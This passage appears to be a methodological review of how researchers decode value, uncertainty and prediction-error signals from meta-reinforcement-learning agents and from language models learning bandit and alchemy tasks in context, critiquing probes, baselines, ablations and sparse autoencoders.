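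The agent therefore learns faster when rewards are volatile, but this does not show that any unit represents volatility. A learner that always assumes the same chance of a jump will also learn faster after a surprising reward, and volatile episodes contain more surprises. Comparing trials that have the same recent rewards but follow either a calm or a volatile stretch could separate these two explanations.

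The same group's follow-up, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), related the activations of single units in the network to recent actions, recent rewards and value.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also used behavioural evidence. They hypothesised that the hidden state serves as a belief about which task the agent is facing. They compared an ordinary agent, which keeps its hidden state through a series of episodes on one task, with an agent whose hidden state they reset after every episode. They told the reset agent which task it was in from the second episode on. If the ordinary agent carries over a belief about the task, the two should perform alike.

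In a bandit where one arm always paid and the other never did, both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, the best possible average for an agent that has to guess on the first pull. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched during the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. The averages cover 20 training runs.

Alver and Precup took this as confirmation that the hidden state acts as a belief. However, a rule that repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one also scores 9.5 in their bandit, and it needs only the last action and reward. One pull removes all uncertainty in this bandit, so an uncertainty signal would be identical to a marker for the first trial. The study supports the claim that the agent has a memory for task identity, but Alver and Precup inferred this without decoding anything from the activations.

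### Decoding the beliefs of an ideal observer

In this literature, a belief is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would hold over the hidden facts of a task. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to estimate value and could decode such beliefs from the networks' activations. A network can therefore acquire something like a belief without being trained to represent one.

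For a two-armed bandit that pays 1 or 0, the belief comes down to four counts: how often the agent has pulled each arm, and how often each arm has paid. These determine both value and uncertainty. After k rewards in n pulls, an arm's mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as before, and its variance is

(k + 1)(n − k + 1)/((n + 2)²(n + 3))

An arm that gave a reward on its only pull and an arm that gave a reward on three of four pulls both have a mean of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.18, respectively.

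*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison of hidden states with beliefs. The study trained two kinds of agent. Each had 256 recurrent units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer (8 units in most of the bandits) that feeds the policy. The conventional agent learned only from rewards. In the predictive agent, the recurrent units and the bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the policy learned from rewards.

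Kuo and colleagues took their method from Mikulik and colleagues (2020), *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. It uses two mappings. A decoding regression predicts the beliefs from the activations, and an encoding regression predicts the activations from the whole belief. Kuo and colleagues used a small nonlinear network for each mapping, trained it on 300 to 1,000 episodes and tested it on the same number of new ones.

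The reverse mapping, from belief to hidden state, detects activity that the belief doesn't determine. Suppose an agent wins on arm A and then loses on arm B, or gets the same two results in the opposite order. Each arm's win and loss counts are the same in both cases, so the belief is too. If the hidden states differ, a decoder can still recover the belief from each one, but no mapping from the belief can predict both.

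The table gives the mean squared errors from the test episodes, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Mapping | Conventional agent, recurrent layer | Conventional agent, bottleneck | Predictive agent, recurrent layer | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Activations to beliefs | 1.19 | 5.41 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| Two-armed bandit | Beliefs to activations | 11.43 | 5.38 | 21.37 | 0.81 |
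| Changing bandit | Activations to beliefs | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Changing bandit | Beliefs to activations | 10.26 | 2.38 | 4.86 | 1.09 |
| Oracle bandit | Activations to beliefs | 0.51 | 6.45 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Oracle bandit | Beliefs to activations | 53.72 | 51.29 | 39.33 | 2.33 |

In the ordinary bandit, both agents came close to the optimal reward. Beliefs were easy to decode from both recurrent layers, but they left much of the variation in those layers unexplained. This agrees with Mikulik and colleagues, who found near-optimal choices in agents whose hidden states were not equivalent to the minimal belief. Only the predictive agent's bottleneck had low errors in both directions.

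Kuo and colleagues conclude that predictive training brings the representation closer to the ideal one. The reverse mapping supports this, but the decoding results are mixed. In the version of the changing bandit where the two arms had different payoff probabilities, the predictive bottleneck had a higher decoding error (0.93) than the conventional one (0.34). Comparing the reverse errors between agents also requires some care, because a mean squared error depends on how widely the activations vary. An R² for each layer would be easier to compare.

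The changing bandit has a further limitation for anyone interested in uncertainty. Each arm has a payoff probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 and switches between them with a probability of 0.1 per step. The belief about an arm is therefore a single number, the probability that it is now in its good state. If v is the arm's expected payoff, the standard deviation of its payoff probability is

σ = √((v − 0.1)(0.9 − v))

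Uncertainty here is a fixed function of value, greatest at v = 0.5. For a single arm, we therefore could not tell a unit that tracks uncertainty from one that responds most to values near 0.5.

### Decodable but not used

The oracle bandit has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh gives less than any of them on average, but the size of its reward reveals which arm gives 5 (for example, 0.3 means arm 3). The best strategy is to pull the eleventh arm once and the revealed arm from then on. An agent trained by Wang and colleagues learned this strategy in a similar task, in which each possible reward had its own input unit. Kuo and colleagues gave the reward as a single number. Their predictive agent learned the optimal strategy, while the conventional agent learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not consistently use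 the information it gave.

The conventional agent's recurrent layer seems to contain the oracle's answer, but most of that information is missing from the bottleneck, the layer that directly determines the choice. The decoding error is 0.51 in the recurrent layer and 6.45 in the bottleneck. A decoder that gave every arm a probability of 0.1 would have an error of about 9 once the oracle has answered, if the error is an average over the ten arms. The errors in both layers varied widely between training runs.

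Even the low error in the recurrent layer may be weak evidence of memory. Kuo and colleagues tested their mappings on the histories of an optimal agent, which pulls the winning arm from its second step on. The network receives its last action as an input, so for most of the episode that input identifies the winning arm. A decoder could therefore succeed even if the network kept no memory of what the oracle revealed.

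### The untrained network as a baseline

Kuo and colleagues also decoded beliefs from agents with random weights and found low errors in the recurrent layer, as Mikulik and colleagues had reported earlier. Kuo and colleagues argue that an untrained recurrent network gives almost every history its own hidden state, so a flexible enough decoder can learn which belief corresponds to each state.

Value can be easy to decode even with a linear decoder. Consider one unit of an untrained network that receives the reward r and keeps a fraction λ of its previous activation:

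h ← λh + r

This is a fading sum of past rewards. The Rescorla-Wagner value of a single option is also a fading sum, with 1 − α in place of λ. If successive rewards are independent, the correlation between the two is

√((1 − λ²)(1 − μ²)) / (1 − λμ), where μ = 1 − α

For a learning rate of 0.5, a unit with λ = 0.7 correlates with value at 0.95. No single unit has to match the learning rate closely, because a decoder can combine units that fade at different speeds. Two units with λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7 together explain 99.5% of the variance in value. An R² of 0.95 for value in a trained agent is therefore almost no evidence that training produced the value signal, unless the study also reports the result for an untrained agent.

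The values of separate arms are harder to decode, because the network's state has to record which arm produced each reward. That requires a product of choice and reward, which a sum of the two inputs does not contain. Random nonlinear units compute some of this product even without training, so a regression on an untrained network will usually decode the values of separate arms above chance, but less well than the value of a single option.

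How much an untrained network retains of its past inputs also depends on its initial weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, ran pairs of nearly identical simulations and measured whether the small difference between them grew or shrank. It shrank in trained agents playing mazes and video games, but grew exponentially in networks with random weights. Such a random network would be a weak baseline for value, because small differences in early inputs would soon dominate its activations. The comparison should include untrained networks with several scales of initial weights, and the trained agent should beat the best of them.

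The trained agents in that study also settled into a loop, passing through nearly the same sequence of hidden states in every episode, even though nothing reset the hidden state between episodes. Any variable that rises and falls within an episode will correlate with such a loop, so a regression on these agents should include position within the episode as a predictor.

### The input history as a baseline

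An untrained network shows what random connections can do with the inputs. A simpler baseline leaves out the network and fits the decoder directly to the list of past choices and rewards. With fixed weights and no built-in noise, the hidden state is a function of that list, so it can contain no task information that the list lacks. The network can, however, put the information into a form that a simple decoder can read. The two decoders should therefore be the same kind, for example both linear.

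Some variables are so simple that the raw history always wins. Let a be 1 when the agent pulls arm A and 0 otherwise. The number of pulls of arm A and the number of times it has paid are then

n = Σa and k = Σar

where the sums run over all past trials. A linear regression that has every past a and ar as predictors recovers both counts perfectly, with no network at all. In the 40-step bandit, this takes fewer than 120 predictors for both arms, compared with 256 recurrent units. Decoding the counts from an agent shows that it has kept them, which an agent with a poor memory would not do, but it does not show that the agent has calculated anything from them.

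The formulas for an arm's mean and standard deviation both divide by a function of n, the number of times the arm has been pulled, so neither quantity is a sum of past inputs. If a linear decoder predicts relative uncertainty better from the hidden state than from the complete input history, the network has done part of that calculation. Relative uncertainty is therefore a more informative target than the counts it depends on.

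To test for memory, the researcher fits the decoder to only the last one, two or five trials and looks for the shortest history that does as well as the hidden state. If the last trial alone is enough, as it might be for much of the oracle bandit, the result is not evidence of a belief.

### Control tasks for the decoder

A probe with many inputs can memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels as a control task. A probe that does well on this task has learned the labels itself, since nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its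 accuracy on the control task.

In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, each pull has four possible outcomes, so there are 85 possible histories of up to three pulls (1 + 4 + 16 + 64). A linear decoder that reads 256 hidden units has 257 parameters. If the 85 hidden states are linearly independent, the decoder can fit any 85 labels exactly, including random ones.

Holding out whole bandits does not prevent memorisation of short histories, because the same histories occur again in the held-out bandits. The early trials are also when uncertainty changes most. After ten pulls there are more than a million possible histories, too many to memorise realistically.

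To build the control task, the researcher assigns a fixed random number to each short history and trains the same decoder to predict it. If the decoder reaches an R² of 0.95 for relative uncertainty and 0.90 for the random numbers, most of its success on early trials could be memorisation. Two remedies are to penalise large weights more heavily and to hold out histories instead of bandits, so that the test includes only sequences of choices and rewards the decoder has never seen. Unlike a permutation test, which breaks the link between history and label, the control task gives the decoder a consistent but meaningless link to learn.

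Kuo and colleagues used nonlinear mappings with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, which can memorise more than a linear decoder can. Their reverse mapping and their comparison with untrained agents address part of the concern about memorisation. They also ran each policy on the translated states and measured how much reward it lost. In the changing bandits, the loss was similarly small for the bottlenecks of both agents, which suggests that the extra activity in the conventional agent's bottleneck had little influence on that agent's choices.

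### Position and self-imposed targets

The study of foraging agents by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is sometimes more useful for its method than for what it shows about exploration. Their linear decoder (a ridge regression, which penalises large weights) recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point from the recurrent units. It beat the displacement baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, but decoded position relative to the agent's own orientation only at chance. One decoder worked across many arenas, probably because they all had the same size and orientation.

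However, the agents had been trained to report their position. A small output layer predicted position from the same hidden state that the policy used, and training penalised its errors. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, decoding fell to chance. The agents also performed worse in large arenas, so the position signal was probably useful to them, but learning from reward alone did not produce it. The same caution applies to studies of uncertainty in agents trained to output it. A decoder will find the signal that the training objective created, so the informative comparison is with an otherwise identical agent trained without that objective.

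The study also includes a variable called uncertainty, which is the error in the agent's position output on earlier visits to a food patch and was not derived from the hidden state. In a regression on the agents' choices, agents were more likely to return to patches where their past errors were larger. This is evidence that behaviour is related to prediction error, but the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty could be quite different from its actual error, and nobody tested whether its activations contained such an estimate.

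### Estimating uncertainty from the network's sensitivity

Another approach does not start from the uncertainty of an ideal observer. It was developed by de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, who treated the hidden state as the agent's single best guess about the task and estimated how wide a distribution around that guess would be. The Laplace approximation does this by fitting a normal distribution to the peak of a more complicated one. In the simplest case, its precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) is

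Λ = Σ JᵢJᵢᵀ

where Jᵢ measures how strongly a small change in the hidden state would affect the network's update for observation i. The method needs no retraining, so it can be applied to an ordinary agent after the fact.

De Vries and colleagues tested it on agents with recurrent LSTM units in a five-armed bandit and a small grid world, using 30 random seeds. An ideal observer's distribution should narrow as evidence accumulates, and each new observation should move it less than the one before. In the ordinary agents, the estimated distribution did narrow, but successive distributions grew further apart. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the agents become more confident without settling on an answer, and call the agents' representations overconfident.

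This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds. Only the version of the method that accumulates its estimates across steps gave this pattern. If each step adds a term of the form JJᵀ to the precision, the distribution has to narrow whatever the network represents. The measure of movement also depends on the distribution's width. For two normal distributions with equal variance σ² whose means differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples it even if the hidden state moves just as far.

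A hidden state can also keep changing after an agent's value estimates have converged if some units store the last action or count trials. The estimated width describes the hidden state as a whole, not the value of any arm, so it may not reflect uncertainty about rewards. A researcher could test this by checking whether, across bandits at the same trial number, the width correlates with an ideal observer's total uncertainty.

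### New seeds and new tasks

Kuo and colleagues trained at least five networks of each type, and their results show that several seeds are necessary because a single run can be misleading. In the oracle bandit, the conventional recurrent layer's decoding error averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so a few runs were much worse than the rest.

Transfer to a new task tests whether the decoder has found the variable or something that accompanied it in the original task. Kuo and colleagues tested transfer of behaviour by training agents on a task with 70% reliable observations and running them on a version with 80% reliability. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average, compared with −25.6 for the conventional ones. This suggests that the predictive agents' representation is more general, but a direct test would apply the original decoder, with its weights fixed, to activations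 from the new task.

The bandits with dependent arms used by Wang and colleagues would be particularly useful for separating uncertainty from pull counts. The second arm's payoff probability is always one minus the first arm's, so a pull of either arm is equally informative about both. Relative uncertainty is therefore always zero, however unequal the numbers of pulls. Drifting payoffs and unequal noise are other ways to separate uncertainty from pull counts.

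The agent would have to train on both independent and dependent bandits, with a cue showing which kind it faces. The researcher would then fit a decoder for relative uncertainty on the independent bandits and apply it unchanged to the dependent ones. If the decoder's output still follows the difference in pull counts, the decoded signal reflects only those counts. If the output stays near zero, the signal depends on the information the pulls give about the arms, which is much closer to what an exploration bonus would require.

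### Exploration without an uncertainty signal

Even if an agent passes all these tests and its activations contain relative uncertainty, it may explore for another reason. An agent can also explore well without any signal that makes uncertain options attractive.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents to maximise reward with no bonus for exploration. The agents used a language model with 3 billion parameters. It is a transformer, not a recurrent network, so it reads the recent history of actions and rewards directly instead of summarising it in a hidden state. In a three-armed bandit whose payoffs stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, the trained agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1. When the payoffs changed after every episode,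 or the agent could see only the last 32 symbols of its history, its score dropped to about zero.

Those results fit the usual view that agents explore because information helps them earn more reward later. Rentschler and Roberts then removed that incentive by setting the discount factor for later episodes to zero, so that only reward from the current episode counted in training. Performance in the bandit hardly changed. Choices still varied at first and became more consistent with experience. In a grid world, where finding the goal takes many steps, removing the incentive lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

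They suggest that choosing the transformer's highest reward prediction resembles Thompson sampling because the predictions vary with irrelevant details of the history. This explanation is untested, since they did not examine any activations. They also judged exploration mainly by total reward, which a learner can earn without seeking information.

A simpler mechanism could also contribute. Suppose an ideal observer always chooses the arm with the higher estimated mean. If it pulls arm A first and receives nothing, A's estimated mean falls from 1/2 to 1/3 while that of the untried arm B stays at 1/2, so the observer switches to B. It appears to explore the uncertain arm, although uncertainty played no part in the choice. The choice regression can help identify such an agent, because its weight on relative uncertainty should be zero once the regression includes value. An agent that imitates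 Thompson sampling should have a positive weight on V/TU.

Regression on the activations can also mislead in the other direction, because even a purely greedy agent has to track how much evidence it has. Take the two arms from before, one rewarded on its only pull and the other on three of four. Both have a mean of 0.67, but one more unrewarded pull of each would lower the means to 0.50 and 0.57. To update them correctly, the network has to represent the two arms differently even while their values are equal. A decoder could then recover uncertainty from an agent that uses it only to adjust its learning rate.

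A useful control is to train two agents with the same architecture on the same bandits, rewarding one over the whole block and the other only for the current pull. If relative uncertainty is equally easy to decode from both, but only the first agent favours uncertain arms, then the presence of the signal does not explain the exploration, and the difference must lie in how the policy uses the signal.

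## Language models that learn from reward in the prompt

A large language model can learn a bandit task or a simple game from a prompt that lists its earlier choices and their rewards. During this in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the learning takes place in the activations, as in a recurrent agent. But the model was trained mainly to predict text, so it usually has no critic whose value estimates researchers could compare with the activations. A transformer also doesn't need to carry value estimates from one trial to the next, because it can recompute them from the whole prompt at every step.

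Two studies used sparse autoencoders to look for learning variables in language models that learn from reward in the prompt. One found latents that resemble prediction errors, and the other found latents that correlate with uncertainty. Both examined Llama 3 models, which Meta released in 2024, so their results may not hold for later models.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of blocks, or layers. Each block adds its output to the vector, so information from early blocks can remain available to later ones. This running sum is called the residual stream. In the largest model the two studies analysed, it has 8,192 numbers per token and passes through 80 blocks.

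### Prediction errors in Llama 3

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to a state labelled "apple" or "orange" and earned no points. The second choice, also left or right, earned a fixed number of points. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes each, the model often learned the best path, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

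Of the three models compared, Q-learning explained the choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). It updates the value of each action with a prediction error that includes the value of the next state. A myopic version that ignores the next state scored 2,864, and a model that repeats frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

Q-learning's advantage over the myopic model is consistent across runs (p = 0.001) but small. The first seven episodes of each run used random actions, which left 4,600 choices made by Llama. If the scores cover only those choices, the Q-learning model gave a typical choice a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the myopic model and 0.50 for guessing.

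The myopic model also has no basis for the first choice in an episode, since that choice never earns points directly. The comparison therefore mainly shows that Llama had learned which first move leads to more points. It could have learned this without using prediction errors, for example by copying the best episode in the prompt. When a reviewer raised this possibility, Demircan and colleagues tested a look-up model that finds and copies the best episode, and it fitted Llama's choices less well than Q-learning did.

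They then trained a separate autoencoder for each block, using activations from the token just before each choice. The training data included two further versions of the game, in which the points or the effects of the first choice changed halfway through, because these changes cause large prediction errors. The latent that best matched the prediction error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. In the example runs they plotted, its activation jumped when the game changed.

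To test whether the prediction-error latent affects behaviour, the researchers replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the latent to zero. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices fitted the Q-learning model less well. Zeroing the latent in that block that correlated least with prediction errors did not make the fit worse. When they multiplied the prediction-error latent by −10 instead of zeroing it, latents in later blocks correlated less with both values and prediction errors.

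### Other explanations of the latent

Only a few dozen latents varied in each of the 80 blocks, so Demircan and colleagues picked the best of about 2,000 candidates. This selection exaggerates the correlation somewhat, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 0.58 with thousands of steps in 100 separate runs.

The bigger problem is that the researchers defined the prediction error as an average over the last four steps partly because this window fitted the activations well. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore not an independent test. It would have been if they had chosen the window from behaviour alone or tested the chosen latent on new runs.

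The prediction error also has a strong trend. If an action always gives the same reward, the error shrinks by 10% with each repetition at the learning rate used. Over 30 repetitions, its correlation with the repetition number is −0.93, so a latent that fades over the run would match it closely. The games that changed halfway through help because they break this trend. Pairing each run's activations with the errors from another run, as in the permutation tests for slow signals, would show how much of the latent's correlation with the error comes from the trend. The latent could also follow reward, which only a regression with reward and expectation as separate predictors would reveal.

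The ablation is more convincing than the correlation, but its control is weak. Both conditions used reconstructed activations, so reconstruction error does not explain the difference between them. However, the latent with the lowest correlation may be rarely active or have little influence on the output, so zeroing it might change little whatever the other latent encodes. A better control would be a latent that is equally active and contributes as much to the residual stream, but does not follow prediction errors. Multiplying by −10 is harder still to interpret. These latents can't be negative in normal operation, so the intervention creates activations that the model never produces by itself. The weaker correlations in later blocks could result from general damage to the model.

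None of this evidence concerns exploration. The game has only four complete paths, and the first seven episodes were random, so the probability that a run had included the best path before Llama's first choice was 1 − (3/4)⁷, or 87%. After that, Llama mostly needed to recognise the best result in the prompt and repeat it. Demircan and colleagues did not look for a latent that tracks uncertainty, and this game would have been poorly suited to finding one.

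### A grid, a graph and two other models

In a second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of fifty Q-learning agents learning to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid, and predicted each next move. It predicted the same moves less well when Demircan and colleagues replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Some latents now correlated with the prediction error at 0.75 or more. Zeroing four of them, each in a different block, made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing the least correlated latents in the same blocks had very little effect.

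These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.58 from the first game, because the error here was averaged over the entire history and so changes more slowly. Values in a grid with a fixed goal also depend on the distance to the goal, and the prompt gives the agent's coordinates at every step. A latent that tracks closeness to the goal could therefore look like a value latent.

The look-up model predicted the agents' moves about as well as Llama did in this grid, so Demircan and colleagues tried a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting point in each episode. The look-up model's accuracy fell to about chance, but Llama's did not. This rules out simple copying of the best episode, but not a learner that infers the goal's coordinates and moves towards them, which would not need prediction errors either.

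In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk between 15 words arranged in three groups and predicted the next word. Demircan and colleagues compared its latents with the successor representation, a table of how often each state is likely to follow another, with later visits counting for less. A learner can build this table from prediction errors about states instead of rewards. The latents' maximum correlation was 0.62 with this table and 0.49 with a simpler table of one-step transition probabilities. For the corresponding error signals, the maximum correlations were 0.60 and 0.18.

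The prediction error for each word contains a term that equals 1 whenever the walk is at that word. Early in learning, a latent that only marks the current word would therefore correlate with the prediction error. Zeroing the best latent lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the maximum possible was 25%).

The numbers for Llama are the same as in Demircan and colleagues' October 2024 preprint. The published version adds the look-up model, the larger grid and replications in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models played the two-choice game worse than Llama, but their latents correlated with the learning variables to a similar degree. A latent can evidently resemble a prediction error even in a model that learns little from its rewards, much as an agent can contain an uncertainty signal that it does not use.

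### Proofs that transformers can compute prediction errors

A transformer can in principle learn from prediction errors within a single forward pass. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to estimate values in randomly generated tasks. They proved that with the weights this training produced, each layer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning, which updates values using the prediction error δ.

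The prompt in their proof is a table with one column per step. A column contains a description φ(s) of the state, the discounted description γφ(s′) of the next state, and the reward r. The last column contains the state whose value the model has to estimate. The estimated value of a state is w·φ(s), where w starts at zero and each layer changes it to

w + Σᵢ [rᵢ + γw·φ(s′ᵢ) − w·φ(sᵢ)] φ(sᵢ)

The term in square brackets is the prediction error for step i. Suppose state A leads to B without a reward, B leads back to A with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.5. If the prompt contains each step once, the layers produce the following numbers.

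| Layers completed | Value of A | Value of B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The true values are 0.67 and 1.33, and the estimates get closer to them with each layer.

In this construction, a single unit holds the prediction errors. Before the first layer, its activation in each column is the reward. After each layer, it is the current prediction error for that step, except in the last column, where it is the negative of the estimated value. A researcher who ran an encoding regression on this unit could call it a reward unit, a prediction-error unit or a value unit, depending on the layer and column.

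The errors also change differently from those in an ordinary Q-learning model, which learns from one trial at a time. Here every layer processes all the steps in the prompt at once, and the errors shrink from layer to layer. If Llama worked this way, the prediction error to look for in block 34 would be what remains after the earlier layers, which may differ from the trial-by-trial error in the regression.

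Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, asked why training would find such weights. They proved that the weights are a global minimum of the training loss when a transformer is trained to estimate values, and that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of layers grows. Both proofs assume a neatly arranged prompt and a simplified transformer without the softmax step that normally decides how much attention each token gets. The proofs show that prediction errors are a plausible mechanism, but not that a model trained on ordinary text uses them. They also don't cover exploration, because the model estimates values without choosing actions.

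### Uncertainty and empowerment in an alchemy game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) did examine exploration, using Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and 3,452 of their 259,560 possible combinations work. A combination always gives the same result, so a player who has tried it once knows its outcome.

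They measured two reasons to choose an element. One is uncertainty, which they defined as

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of trials and t is how often the model has already used the element. The other is empowerment, which measures how many future options a choice opens. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" has much more empowerment. For a combination of elements A and B, it is

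E(A, B) = P(success) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

Pan and colleagues took these estimates from a neural network built for an earlier study of human players. They raised an element's empowerment after a successful combination and lowered it slightly after a failed one.

The models played 500 trials per game. Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B 25, and GPT-4o (August 2024) 35. People discovered 42 in the same number of trials. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), which reasons at length before answering, discovered 177. Recipes for this game are easy to find online, so part of such a score may come from memory.

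In a regression on the models' choices, most models had an empowerment weight near zero, well below people's, while o1 had the highest weights on both empowerment and uncertainty. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, raised the uncertainty weight (p < 0.001) but not the empowerment weight (p = 0.29). Temperature acts only on the final selection of words, so it can't strengthen an uncertainty signal inside the model for a given prompt. But more random choices make a model reuse the same elements less often, and that alone could raise the uncertainty weight.

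Next, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's activations for the available elements. In the 70B model, uncertainty correlated most strongly with a latent in layer 2 (r = 0.73) and empowerment with one in layer 72 (r = 0.55). The latent that best predicted whether the model would choose an element was in layer 1. They concluded that the model chooses an element before it has processed empowerment, or "thinks too fast".

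### Is the early signal uncertainty?

The uncertainty formula depends only on the trial number and the use count, and the trial number has little effect. If an element's use count stays the same, its uncertainty rises by only 16% between trials 100 and 500. At trial 100, an element that the model has never used has an uncertainty of 2.15, compared with 0.54 for one that it has used 15 times. The variable therefore mostly measures how rarely an element appears in the history.

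That is a poor measure of what a player doesn't know. In an inventory of 42 elements, an element that the player has used 15 times still has at least 27 untested partners, while the player may have already combined another with nearly everything.

An early layer could easily pick up the use count. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens, can match a word to its earlier copies and produce an output that depends on how many there are. The word's identity alone may also be enough to produce a correlation with uncertainty. If a model uses water and fire far more often than most other elements, a latent that responds to the names of the basic elements will correlate negatively with uncertainty in every game.

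The correlation of 0.73 may have an even simpler explanation. Pan and colleagues describe the prompt as rules, inventory and trial history. If the prompt has that order, and the activations come from the names in the inventory, those activations can't contain the use counts, because a token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens and the history comes later. The correlation would then have to come from the names themselves or from their order in the list.

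Two changes to the prompt could distinguish a latent that represents uncertainty from one that counts repetitions. A researcher could keep the inventory the same and vary how often one element appears in the history. If the latent doesn't change, it does not follow the count. The researcher could also keep the history the same and add a sentence saying that water has no further successful combinations. This removes the uncertainty about water but barely changes how often the word appears, so the latent should respond strongly only if it represents uncertainty.

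### Do the models decide too early?

The claim that Llama decides too early rests on the layers where the best latents were found.

| Model | Layers in total | Uncertainty | Choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

In both models, the best latent for empowerment comes after the best latent for choice. But the finding that choice and uncertainty appear together at the very start of the network did not replicate in the smaller model, where the choice latent is near the middle, well after the uncertainty latent.

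A latent can predict a choice without being part of the decision. If a model tends to repeat familiar elements, anything that distinguishes familiar elements from unfamiliar ones will predict its choices, including the names in layer 1. The decision could still happen in layer 75, because early information remains in the residual stream, where later layers can combine it with empowerment. Pan and colleagues also found the choice latent by comparing the largest regression weights across layers. A latent that usually takes small values gets a larger weight for the same effect, so the layer with the largest weight may not be the one that predicts choices best.

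A more direct test would use two prompts that lead to different choices. The researcher would copy the residual stream at the last token before the answer from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. The first layer at which copying also transfers the choice is the layer by which the information that determines the choice has reached that token. If that layer comes after layer 72, the choice was not fixed too early.

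Pan and colleagues zeroed the empowerment latent in the 70B model, which lowered the model's empowerment weight further. This is some evidence that the latent affects choices, although the weight was small to begin with. The same ablation had very little effect in the 8B model.

Zeroing the uncertainty latent in the 70B model made most trials invalid, because the model named elements it didn't have. Too few valid trials remained to run the choice regression, so the ablation did not test whether the latent drives exploration. Zeroing a latent that helps the model recognise or keep track of words would produce the same breakdown. Damage to the uncertainty latent in layer 2 also passes through 78 further layers, while damage to the empowerment latent in layer 72 passes through only eight, so the larger effect does not show that uncertainty matters more than empowerment.

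The 8B model gives slightly better evidence, because the regression could be run after the ablation and the uncertainty weight fell substantially. But performance also fell, and even the intact model had discovered only nine elements. To show a specific effect on exploration, an ablation would have to lower the uncertainty weight while the model still follows the rules and chooses between familiar elements as before.

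The NeurIPS 2025 version by Pan and colleagues keeps the claim about early layers and adds a comparison of written reasoning. GPT-4o reasoned more quickly and in less detail than DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), a reasoning model that repeatedly went back over combinations and past trials. In the earlier preprint, DeepSeek-R1 had already reached roughly human performance. GPT-4o discovered 43 elements in the preprint when prompted to reason and vary its choices, compared with 35 before, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30).

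Longer written reasoning probably helps with this game. A model that writes more before answering runs through the same stack of layers once for every token it writes, and can use its earlier words as notes. It does not decide in a later layer, so the success of reasoning models is not evidence for the claim about layers.

### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because testing 8,192 activations in every block would require many comparisons, and because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A linear probe also deals with both problems, because it uses all the activations in a block at once.

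*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests that autoencoders often have no advantage for detecting a known variable. The paper compares classifiers that use autoencoder latents with classifiers that use the activations directly, testing both with scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. These were classification tasks on text, so the findings may not apply to a quantity that changes from trial to trial.

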